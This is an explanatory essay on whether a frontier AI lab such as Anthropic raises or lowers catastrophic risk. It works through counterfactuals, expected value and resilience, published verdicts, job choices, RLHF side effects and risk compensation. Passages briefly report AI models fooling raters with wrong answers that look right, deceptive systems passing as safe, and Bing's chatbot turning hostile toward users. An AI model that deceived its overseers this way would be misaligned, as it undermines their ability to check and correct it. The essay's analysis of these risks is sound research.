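# Sign uncertainty and cluelessness in estimating an AI lab's net effect on risk

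## What it means to ask whether an AI lab raises or lowers risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and warns that such systems could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Its founders believe the company makes such a disaster less likely. Some of its critics believe it makes one more likely, and a few people who have carefully tried to work out the answer say they are unsure which is true. Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. The rest is philosophical, because the answer depends on the far future and on what would have happened if the company had never existed.

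A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The word "lab" dates from when these companies were smaller. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

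Catastrophic risk here means the probability of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Lesser harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot or a wave of layoffs, do not count towards it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) traced the danger to two sources, one technical and one social. A system more competent than human experts might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and its makers might struggle to notice, much as a chess novice struggles to judge a grandmaster's moves. Rapid progress could also disrupt economies and the balance of power between states, and competition could push companies or governments into deploying untrustworthy systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also lists deliberate misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Anthropic's share-offering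 document warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Most of this worry concerns "powerful AI", which Amodei (2026) defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies. He also acknowledges that the risks may never materialize.

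### The premise behind Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the company's position "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

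This premise combines a condition and a comparison, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone might agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals but deny that powerful AI was coming regardless, or at least this soon, if they think its arrival depends on how many well-funded companies are trying to build it.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that a company that cares about safety needs to be at the frontier because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers also need to see how a method's behavior changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need large models to produce convincing evidence of it. On this view, paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because much of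 the work involves training models or examining their internals.

Frontier models are expensive, and Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as a means to the mission because it pays for the research and gives the company a say in policy and industry norms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that rivals copy a successful company's good practices, which he calls the "race to the top". He also states the version of the founding claim most relevant here, that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

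In a 2023 statement, Anthropic described a "difficult trade-off" between keeping safety researchers close to the frontier and speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The argument over the premise became very public on November 18, 2026, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its signatories charge that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) "yet races to build it first". They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the coalition included accelerationists, who want AI to advance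 as fast as possible, as well as AI safety researchers. Amodei, writing the same month, admitted many mistakes but held that the company's record validates its strategy. He argued that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that the whole industry should slow down.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether Anthropic meets a reasonable standard of safety, and the other is whether risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic. Anthropic could fail any such standard and still lower the risk, or behave impeccably and raise it, if its success drew money and competitors into the field. Mowshowitz (2026) allows for the first case in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observing that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation demands.

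The dispute is also partly moral. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory, discusses this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He is unsure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors would, but he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. A company might lower the risk and still fail that duty. The rest of the discussion concerns only how a lab changes the probability of catastrophe, not whether it meets this duty or what benefits AI might bring, such as the cures for disease that Amodei expects.

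### Net effect

The quantity in question is a difference between two probabilities:

net effect = P(catastrophe with the lab) − P(catastrophe without the lab)

An AI lab's net effect on risk is the probability of catastrophe with the lab minus the probability without it. The lab raises risk if this difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative. If the probability of catastrophe were 10.0% without the lab and 10.1% with it, the net effect would be +0.1 percentage points.

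If the catastrophe is extinction, a change of a tenth of a percentage point in its probability, applied to eight billion people, comes to eight million deaths in expectation. "In expectation" refers to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The figure is a way of comparing gambles rather than a forecast of the death toll, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. It explains why people argue so hard over effects this small.

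The two probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, because nobody can count AI catastrophes across many runs of history the way an insurer counts house fires. Two well-informed people can hold different credences without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Waiting will not settle their disagreement, because a century without a catastrophe could mean that the lab helped to prevent one, or that the world was lucky even though the lab raised the risk.

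A large part of anyone's credence here depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic set out three possibilities in 2023. In its optimistic scenario existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should deploy very advanced systems at all. The lab's net effect need not be the same in each, so an overall figure has to average over them:

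expected net effect = sum over scenarios of (credence in the scenario × net effect in that scenario)

The formula works because the difficulty of the problem is a fact about the technology that the lab discovers but does not change. In the optimistic scenario, the lab has close to zero net effect on accident risk, since a catastrophic failure is unlikely with or without it. Anthropic itself says that the stakes of its actions are much lower there. Its research can contribute most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, the lab plans to gather evidence that the techniques cannot work and to warn others. If governments and rivals ignored the warning, the lab's only remaining influence would be whatever it had done to bring the dangerous systems closer. Mowshowitz reaches a similar split less formally. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach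 of its approach, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond it. Two people could thus agree on everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about its net effect, purely because one thinks the technical problem is harder.

### The world without the lab

The second term of the definition, the probability without the lab, is a counterfactual about what would have happened if the lab had not existed, or if it had not taken the action being judged. Amodei's founding claim compares the actual world with one in which nobody ever started Anthropic. An engineer weighing a job offer from the company, or a regulator considering a single model release, makes a narrower comparison between futures that share the same history up to the present. The answers can differ, because the founding might have raised risk even though a particular release lowers it.

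The broad comparison has to account for where Anthropic's staff, money and customers would have gone if the company had never existed, rather than simply removing it from today's world.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic credits members of its founding team with leading the effort to train GPT-3, one of the first large language models of the modern type. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have moved faster, or more carefully, or both. They might also have left anyway and started a different company. Many later hires evidently had other offers from AI companies, since Amodei says he asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Without Anthropic, a good number of them would presumably be doing similar work for a rival, though perhaps with less freedom to work on safety.

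It is harder to trace what Anthropic's funding would otherwise have paid for. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, so most of the money's effects are still to come. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, lists Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties. Google trains its own frontier models and might otherwise have put some of its investment into those. Financial firms such as Sequoia and Altimeter, which the Washington Examiner names among the leaders of a $65 billion funding round, could have invested in another AI company or in something unrelated to AI. Funding Anthropic does little to speed up the field as a whole if the money would otherwise have gone to another frontier lab, but may speed it up a lot if the money would never have reached AI.

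Computing power raises the same problem. Competitors cannot use the chips that Anthropic has reserved, but orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and the extra capacity eventually serves everyone.

The lab's customers brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Without the lab, many of them would have bought a competing model. OpenAI and Google would then have more revenue to spend on research, and one fewer strong competitor pressing them to release quickly. These changes could push risk in opposite directions, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

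Any assumption about replacement has to apply to the good effects as well as the bad. If other companies would have built equally capable models on the same schedule, Anthropic did not speed anything up, but if other researchers would have made the same safety discoveries on the same schedule, it gets no credit for those. The founding premise is therefore strongest if capability progress is easy to replace and safety work is hard to replace. That could well be true, since commercial demand rewards capability more reliably than safety. But nobody has observed what would have happened without Anthropic, and a critic who assumes the reverse can reach the opposite verdict from the same public record.

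### The example ledger

Assessors often make the question manageable by dividing the net effect into channels, the causal routes by which a lab changes risk, such as sharing safety research or speeding up competitors. A ledger lists the channels with an estimated effect for each, and the assessor adds up the estimates. The sum is meaningful only if each effect is counted once and every estimate uses the same counterfactual. For example, an assessor who estimates one channel on the assumption that the founders would have stayed at OpenAI must make the same assumption for all the others.

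The ledger below uses invented figures that are easy to add and don't describe any real lab. The figures are in percentage points of catastrophe probability, and a plus sign means more risk.

| Channel | Why it changes risk | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speeding up AI | Dangerous systems arrive sooner, with less time to prepare | +0.2 to +1.0 | +0.6 |
| B. Safety research that others use | Other developers adopt methods that make their models safer | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.5 |
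| C. Effect on rivals' conduct | Rivals may copy the lab's precautions, or cut corners to keep up with it | −1.0 to +1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Sum of midpoints** | | | **+0.1** |

Channel A raises risk and channel B lowers it throughout their ranges. Channel C ranges from a large reduction in risk to an equally large increase, because the same competitor can shame a rival into behaving better or scare it into rushing.

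If an assessor treats every value in a range as equally likely, the expected value is the midpoint. Expected values can be added even when the channels are related, so this assessor can sum the last column: 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.0 = +0.1. By this method, the imaginary lab raises the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point.

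## Uncertainty about the size of an effect and uncertainty about its direction

The imaginary lab's total of +0.1 is a sum of midpoints, and a midpoint does not show how wide the range is or whether it crosses zero. Channel B, the safety research that other developers use, might cut risk by 0.2 points or by 0.8. The size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of four, but the whole range is a reduction in risk. Channel C, the effect on rivals' conduct, runs from −1.0 to +1.0. This channel could have the largest effect in the ledger, for better or worse, even though its midpoint is zero.

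Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an effect raises or lowers risk. The net effect has a single value in any one scenario, such as one where advanced AI turns out to be hard to make safe and rivals respond to the lab by rushing, but the assessor does not know which scenario is real. The assessor is uncertain about the sign if they give a non-negligible share of their credence both to scenarios where the net effect is below zero and to scenarios where it is above zero.

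The size of an effect can be very uncertain even when its direction is known. If an effect is somewhere between −0.1 and −5 points, its size is uncertain by a factor of fifty, but it lowers risk anywhere in that range. An effect between −0.01 and +0.01 points has an unknown direction but is too small to matter to almost anyone. Sign uncertainty is a difficult problem when the effect could be large in either direction.

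### Probability, expected value and resilience

Someone who calls a lab good on balance might mean that it more likely than not lowers risk, that it lowers risk in expectation, or that their credence is what philosophers call resilient, meaning that new arguments and evidence would barely change it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse.

Take a lab with a 60% chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe by 1 point and a 40% chance of adding 2 points:

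expected net effect = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+2) = −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 points

This lab probably lowers risk, but it raises risk by 0.2 points in expectation. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is 16 million additional deaths in expectation. With effects of these sizes, the chance of helping would have to be above two thirds for the lab to lower risk in expectation. The reverse is also possible. A lab with a 40% chance of cutting risk by 2 points and a 60% chance of adding 1 point probably raises risk, but it lowers risk by 0.2 points in expectation. We therefore can't infer the direction of a lab's expected effect from its probability of helping without also knowing the sizes of the possible effects.

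Resilience concerns how much evidence lies behind a probability. Suppose you have a coin that may be bent, and you start out thinking every possible bias equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives your credence that the next toss will be heads:

credence in heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a credence of 1/2 that the next toss will land heads, both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the credence for the untested coin rises to 2/3, while the credence for the tested coin rises only to 502/1003, or about 50.05%. Only the credence for the tested coin is resilient, meaning that it changes little with new evidence. A credence about an AI lab's net effect is much more like the one for the untested coin, because nobody has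 observed history both with and without the lab.

Low resilience means that an estimate could easily change with new evidence, not that it is too high or too low. If an assessor at 60% expects a month of reading to bring them down to 50%, they should already be at 50%. A coherent assessor with a fragile 60% thinks the next good argument might move them to 75% or to 45%, but expects no change on average.

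Low resilience matters most when there is time to find out more. Suppose the founders of the 60/40 lab care only about catastrophic risk. On their present credences they should not start the company, because it adds 0.2 points of risk in expectation. If they could learn the direction first, they would start it only if it was going to help. They would then have a 60% chance of cutting risk by 1 point and a 40% chance of changing nothing, for an expected effect of −0.6 points. If no investigation could change their credence, they could not get this improvement and might as well decide today. Some philosophers think a very fragile credence should be replaced with a range of probabilities.

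### One channel of unknown direction

Knowing that channel A, speeding up AI, raises risk and that channel B lowers it does not settle the direction of the total, because together they could come to anything from −0.6 to +0.8 points. Channel C, the effect on rivals, makes the direction considerably more uncertain, because it can reverse the sign of the total wherever A and B lie in their ranges. If A and B take the values least favorable to the lab, +1.0 and −0.2, they add 0.8 points, and a value of −1.0 for C brings the total down to −0.2. If they take the most favorable values, +0.2 and −0.8, they remove 0.6 points, and a value of +1.0 for C brings the total up to +0.4.

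Two assessors might both accept the midpoints for A and B, which sum to +0.1. One thinks that rivals mostly copy the lab's precautions and puts C at −0.5, for a total of −0.4. The other thinks that rivals mostly cut corners to keep up and puts C at +0.5, for a total of +0.6. They could refine their shared estimates of how much the lab speeds up AI and how much its research helps, and still disagree about whether the lab should exist.

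Suppose we still assume that every value in a range is equally likely, and now also that the channels vary independently. The chance that the lab raises risk is then 62.5% with only A and B in the ledger, and 55% with C included. The expected value is +0.1 in both cases because C has a midpoint of zero. So an assessor who discovers a big new consideration that could raise or lower risk should become less sure of the direction, though their expected value may not change.

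The independence assumption probably doesn't hold, because a lab that speeds up AI a great deal is likely to alarm its rivals more. High values of A and C would then tend to occur together, which would spread the possible totals more widely without changing the +0.1.

### Verdicts on Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Claude's Constitution, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 and publicly explained why. His first-pass view was that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do some useful things that are much easier for a frontier company, such as doing safety research on frontier models with results everyone can use, demonstrating alarming behavior in those models, and supporting the right kind of regulation. He weighed these against the company's role in intensifying the race, bringing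 dangerous systems closer, and deploying risky ones.

That is a claim about expected value, and he immediately qualified it. He thought that most action in AI suffers from sign uncertainty, and even allowing for that, he was less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good on balance. He may have meant that his probability was not far above one half, or that it was higher but could easily change. He gave neither a probability nor sizes for the possible effects, so nobody can check how he weighed the benefits against the harms.

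He supported the verdict partly with a thought experiment in which he imagined the present AI landscape without Anthropic and felt worse about it. He warned that the exercise only works if you also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which most people probably don't do. He was also wary of counting benefits that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, which means discounting some of the benefits he listed himself.

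Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes the disaster or plays an important part in it. This is compatible with his verdict, because a lab can account for much of the risk and still lower the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 10% without the lab and 9% with it, made up of 3% from the lab's own systems and 6% from everyone else's. The lab has then lowered the risk by one percentage point, even though it is responsible for a third of what remains.

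When he wrote this, he was about to join the company and planned to accept its equity for the time being, though he acknowledged that a financial stake could distort his judgment. That is a reason to give his verdict less weight as testimony, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Less favorable estimates came from a 2025 online forum exchange. One participant suggested scoring AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with the worst company at −100 and a beneficial one above zero. A minus sign therefore means harm, the opposite of the ledger's convention. Another participant's median guess was −75 for Anthropic and −100 for an average AI company. This person thought Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be somewhat less likely to kill everyone. They also gave a significant probability,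 though below 50%, to Anthropic having the worst actual consequences of any AI company, because its attention to safety might reassure people enough to prevent good regulation.

A third participant said that their uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude and that all the numbers were negative. They thought Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI because it is so effective at drawing in people who worry about extinction and getting them to go along with commercial incentives. This participant's uncertainty was almost entirely about size, since they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how much harm Anthropic does and still have no doubt about the direction. Carlsmith, who knows the company far better, was less sure of the direction.

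Whether a score of −75 means that Anthropic raises or lowers risk depends on where each dollar would otherwise have gone. If the scores don't already account for this, a dollar that Anthropic takes from an average AI company replaces −100 with −75, an improvement of 25, while a dollar that would never have gone into AI does 75 of harm. The gains and losses balance if three quarters of Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to average AI companies. Above that share, someone could accept the −75 and still conclude that Anthropic lowers risk. The participant who proposed the figure evidently doesn't think Anthropic lowers risk, given the remark about competition.

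### Verdicts on AI safety work as a whole

The best-known estimate of this kind is about AI safety projects rather than a lab. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, gave it in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people working on well-defined AI safety projects could be about 60% confident that they were helping, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", and that the more considerations a person learned about, the closer their estimate would get to just above 50%.

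Karnofsky was talking about one person choosing one project and judging it by its effect on the whole future, over billions of years. When Wiblin suggested looking ahead 20 to 50 years, Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 was more reasonable for someone with a smaller scope in mind. Judging a project by its effect on the whole future also raises questions that aren't part of estimating its net effect on catastrophic risk, such as whether the universe would be worse off under AIs than under humans. It would therefore be a mistake to quote his odds as the probability that Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe.

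Even the 60/40 in that conversation is ambiguous. Wiblin first contrasted a 60% chance of helping with a 40% chance of being neutral or harmful. Later he said that almost all of this work will probably make no difference, and that he meant the odds for the cases where it does. If nine projects in ten make no difference, 60/40 among the rest means a 90% chance of no effect, a 4% chance of harming and a 6% chance of helping, far below the 60% in his first version.

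Odds close to even can still justify a lot of effort. If a project has a 51% chance of cutting catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point and a 49% chance of adding 1 point, it lowers the risk by 0.02 points in expectation, which amounts to 1.6 million lives if the catastrophe is extinction. Karnofsky recommended the field on similar grounds, since even slightly favorable odds are worth having on what may be the most important event in human history. But this calculation assumes that the possible harm and benefit are the same size. If the harm were 5% larger, the project would raise risk in expectation. Nobody knows the sizes of these effects to within 5%, so when the odds are this close, knowing them does little to show whether the project raises or lowers expected risk.

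Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than that, because the noise shrinks as the sample grows. If 10,000 projects each have an independent 51% chance of doing good, and all their effects are the same size, the chance that the good ones outnumber the bad is about 98%. For 100 projects, it is about 54%.

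This averaging reduces uncertainty much less for a single lab. A lab has thousands of employees, but their work feeds into the same few models and the same corporate strategy. If that strategy turns out to raise risk, nearly all of their work contributes to the harm, and hiring more people increases it. A person could therefore be confident about the direction of the safety field's effect on risk but quite unsure about the direction of any one lab's.

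Karnofsky's view of Anthropic is much more positive than the odds he gives a single project. He told Wiblin that he certainly thinks the company is having a big positive impact, but immediately added that he is married to its president and is not a neutral party. The two views are compatible, since someone can think highly of a company's work and still doubt that anyone can foresee its effects over a billion years.

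Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, put the probability that AI safety work has been good on balance so far at "maybe 60%". Schmied said this estimate had very low resilience and would not call it a properly considered view. Schmied did not estimate how large the benefit or harm might be, so the field, like the lab in the worked example, could be 60% likely to have helped and still have raised risk in expectation.

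Schmied's verdict on the field is partly a verdict on labs, since the list of possible harms includes the safety community's contribution to founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who thinks those foundings were a disaster might conclude that the field has raised risk, but could still think that Anthropic lowers risk, given that DeepMind and OpenAI already exist.

The discussion below *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* contains one of the few pieces of evidence about how resilient such estimates should be. A reader asked whether the list was likely to change much. Schmied was torn, because people had known about every item in principle for several years, but the space of possible considerations is so vast that some must be missing. If years of argument have added little to the list, an estimate based on it deserves somewhat more trust. But Anthony DiGiovanni,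 who writes about such problems, argued in a different exchange with Schmied that the effects people can think of are a tiny and biased sample of the ones that matter. That exchange was about stranger effects, such as those on whoever might be simulating our world. If his argument also applies to the list, the list's stability is poor evidence that the estimate is sound.

In an earlier essay, *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Schmied argued that people who push very hard towards a goal become more prone to motivated reasoning about it and have less room to step back. The pushing damages their judgment, which they need most when the sign of their impact is in doubt. Schmied also guessed that the most influential people tend to be among the hardest workers. For these reasons, Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's favorable verdicts deserve some discount, and so do the verdicts of critics who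 have spent years campaigning against the labs.

### Taking a job at a lab

Carlsmith thought his decision to join Anthropic depended on whether his working there would do good, not on his verdict about the company. He thought it could do good even at a company that does harm overall. He knew safety-minded people at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and their choice to work there seemed right to him.

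The main objection, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that a new employee tends to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If the company is making the world worse, one more capable person helps it do more harm. He accepts this as a first approximation, but argues that a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that effect, though one has to judge each case separately and allow for bias.

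The example ledger shows when each side is right. Suppose an employee makes the whole lab 1% more effective, an unrealistically large contribution for one person that keeps the arithmetic simple. Using midpoints, this employee adds 1% of +0.1, or +0.001 points. A good recruiter or accountant might come close to this pattern, and for them the objection holds. A researcher who adds 1% to channel B, the safety research that others use, and changes nothing else has an effect of −0.005 points. An engineer who adds 1% to channel A, speeding up AI, has an effect of +0.006. An estimate based on the lab's total of +0.1 would have the wrong sign for the safety researcher and would understate the engineer's harm by a factor of six.

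But a safety researcher probably changes other things too. Better safety work makes the company's models easier to sell and its jobs easier to fill, which brings in money and talent for building stronger systems. If the researcher also adds half a percent to channel A, the job's effect shrinks from −0.005 to −0.002. If the addition to channel A is more than about 0.83%, the job raises risk. One percent of channel C, which covers rivals, could be anything from −0.01 to +0.01, and either extreme is larger than the researcher's whole contribution to safety. The uncertainty about the sign of the lab's effect can therefore extend to an employee's job, even one that looks plainly good from the inside.

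Carlsmith identified two other downsides of joining Anthropic. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and each new employee adds to that concentration and might have been more useful elsewhere. Joining can also signal more trust in the company than the employee has. He decided to accept the first downside and tried to reduce the second by publishing his reservations.

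Some of Anthropic's critics also separate the company from its individual jobs. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says that putting Anthropic at the frontier does no good on balance, but grants that some people there do very useful safety work. Samin has no strong view on whether people should take jobs in alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) at the company, but tells them not to take jobs that advance its models' capabilities. Carlsmith and Samin disagree about Anthropic as a whole, but they could still give the same advice to an engineer choosing between two of its teams.

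Conversely, a lab that lowers risk overall can still offer jobs that raise it. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race on its own, and he could think so without changing his judgment of its record until then.

If one engineer turns down an offer, the company hires the next candidate, so the refusal changes risk only by the difference between the two people. If every suitable candidate refused, the company would have nobody to hire, and the effect could be far larger than the sum of those small differences.

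This matters for people who expect others to reason as they do. Carlsmith mentions approaches to decision-making in which a person takes account of such correlations, or follows the policy they would want everyone in their position to follow. A safety researcher who decides this way has to ask what happens if all similar researchers join. That question is much closer to the question of the whole lab's effect, because the company would be very different if none of them joined. Carlsmith did not try to work through the full calculation. He relied on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knew at AI companies were right to be there, and reasoned that if the intuition is reliable, a company's harmfulness can't by itself show that nobody should work for it.

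## Safety work that may also increase risk

In the example ledger, safety research that other developers use (channel B) lowers risk across its whole range of estimates, but only because its side effects are counted in channels A and C. A safety method that also speeds up AI development or leads rivals to deploy more may raise risk overall.

### Alignment methods that make better products

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI who worried about AI risk did much of the early work on applying RLHF to language models, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

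Training models on human ratings lowers risk most directly by making them less likely to do things that people can see are bad. Researchers can also build on this method to supervise more advanced systems. Human raters will struggle to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, and some proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also train models on expensive human judgments. But a model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and sales attract investment, which brings dangerous systems sooner. The training may also hide problems, because a model can learn to give wrong answers that look right to a rater.

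Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, answered these charges in a 2023 essay and in the comments below it. He argued that the field could not get far with harder problems until someone had the simple methods working. As for the speed-up, he thought that training models to imitate good answers would have been almost as useful commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF on their own once it was profitable. He guessed that his own work in those years brought powerful AI closer by a matter of days. He also thought that withholding a useful method would only delay progress, because people would underestimate the models for longer and progress would then catch up more abruptly. One reader replied that it would be better if everyone then agreed not to rush.

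Another reader thought the harm was far larger. This commenter estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano credited the free and convenient chat interface, and the public not having noticed how good the models had become. He accepted the $10 billion figure after the commenter explained that total AI investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, human-level AI would have come one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money went more directly toward building human-level AI.

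A difference of a few weeks in the estimated loss of preparation time can change the conclusion about whether the RLHF work raised or lowered risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a full year of preparation adds 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, and that the safety research RLHF made possible removes 0.1 points. A loss of one to four weeks, Christiano's estimate, adds about 0.02 to 0.08 points, so the work lowers risk overall. The commenter's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks implies an increase of about 0.15 to 0.31 points, which outweighs the benefit. Christiano's estimate also covers the whole release of ChatGPT, for which he considers RLHF only partly responsible.

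Two product comparisons offer evidence about the effect of RLHF, but neither isolates it. OpenAI trained one model to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest and a slightly later one with full RLHF. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them, though the two may also have differed in other ways. The second comparison involves Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile towards its users in early 2023. One commenter, relying on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, concluded that RLHF makes the difference between a sellable product and an unsellable one. Someone else replied that Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

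Another critic argued that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, the safety researchers changed nothing, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that getting a method earlier matters even if it was coming regardless, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic was right, but an early method gives a head start to companies as well as to safety researchers, so whether it raised or lowered risk depends on which group made more use of it. Christiano conceded that he had expected the more advanced safety methods to start working on fairly small models, when in fact they needed models about a hundred times larger. Waiting for others to develop RLHF would therefore have set safety research back less than he had thought.

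Later work has widened the dispute from RLHF to safety research in general. *What just happened?*, a history of the past decade, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance the leading companies' models that the distinction between alignment and capability research lost most of its meaning. It is easier to show from such a history that these researchers contributed than to show how long the same advances would have taken without them.

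*Safetywashing* (2024) compared the scores of dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. A better score on such a benchmark may mean only that the model is more capable, which is a serious problem for anyone claiming credit for safety progress. But the correlation doesn't show that safety research speeds up capability, because greater capability could be raising the safety scores.

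Two papers from 2026 use argument rather than measurement to address whether safety work accelerates capabilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may hold back capabilities, since developers can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. If so, every success in alignment weakens that constraint. But the constraint protects people only if developers notice that a system is uncontrollable, and a deceptive system might pass as safe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a safety fund that leaks some of its money into capabilities, and derives a limit that the leakage must stay below. The limit is higher if dangerous deployment is far off, and lower if a lot of safety work remains to be done. The paper proposes funding only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities is low, but that correlation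 may not show which work causes the acceleration.

Alignment can also raise risk without speeding up AI development, because a model that does exactly what its user wants is more dangerous when that user wants to kill people. A method that makes models easier to steer therefore lowers risk if the greater danger is a system pursuing its own goals, but may raise it if the greater danger is misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of the increase in misuse risk as an open empirical question, and finds robustness research a good candidate for reducing the trade-off.

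### Safeguards that permit wider use

Suppose a company has an AI system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time the company deploys it, and deploys it once. A new safeguard halves the chance to 1%. The company now feels able to deploy the system in three places. If the accidents are independent:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.01)³ = 2.97%

If a safeguard halves the risk of each deployment from 2% to 1%, but the number of deployments rises from one to three, total risk rises from 2% to about 3% even though the safeguard works as intended. With two deployments, total risk would be 1.99%. Halving the risk of each deployment lowers total risk as long as the number of deployments no more than doubles.

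The example assumes that the three deployments carry independent risks and that the extra deployments don't replace a rival's. A defender of the safeguard could dispute both assumptions. If the danger comes from a single hidden flaw in the model, the deployments share the same risk, and the total could stay close to 1%. If the extra deployments replace those of a rival's system that would have carried a 2% risk each time, the safeguard lowers risk.

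Economists call this behavior risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* explains how the same thing could happen with a single AI lab and no competitors. The lab chooses how capable a system to deploy (C), given the amount of safety work that outsiders have done (S). If the system is safe, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better the lab thinks life without the system is than a catastrophe. A catastrophe is worth zero. In a simple version, the chance of survival falls exponentially with capability, but more slowly the more safety work there is:

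lab's expected benefit = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The lab does best by setting capability, C, equal to S − k, where S is the amount of safety work, or to zero if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37% regardless of S, because the lab raises capability by as much as safety. If k is positive, which the essay considers more typical, additional safety work makes a catastrophe more likely once S exceeds k. More safety work makes a catastrophe less likely only if k is negative, meaning that the people at the lab think life without their AI is worse than the catastrophe.

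That result depends on capability having no upper limit. The table shows the case where k = 1 and the lab can't gain from raising C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
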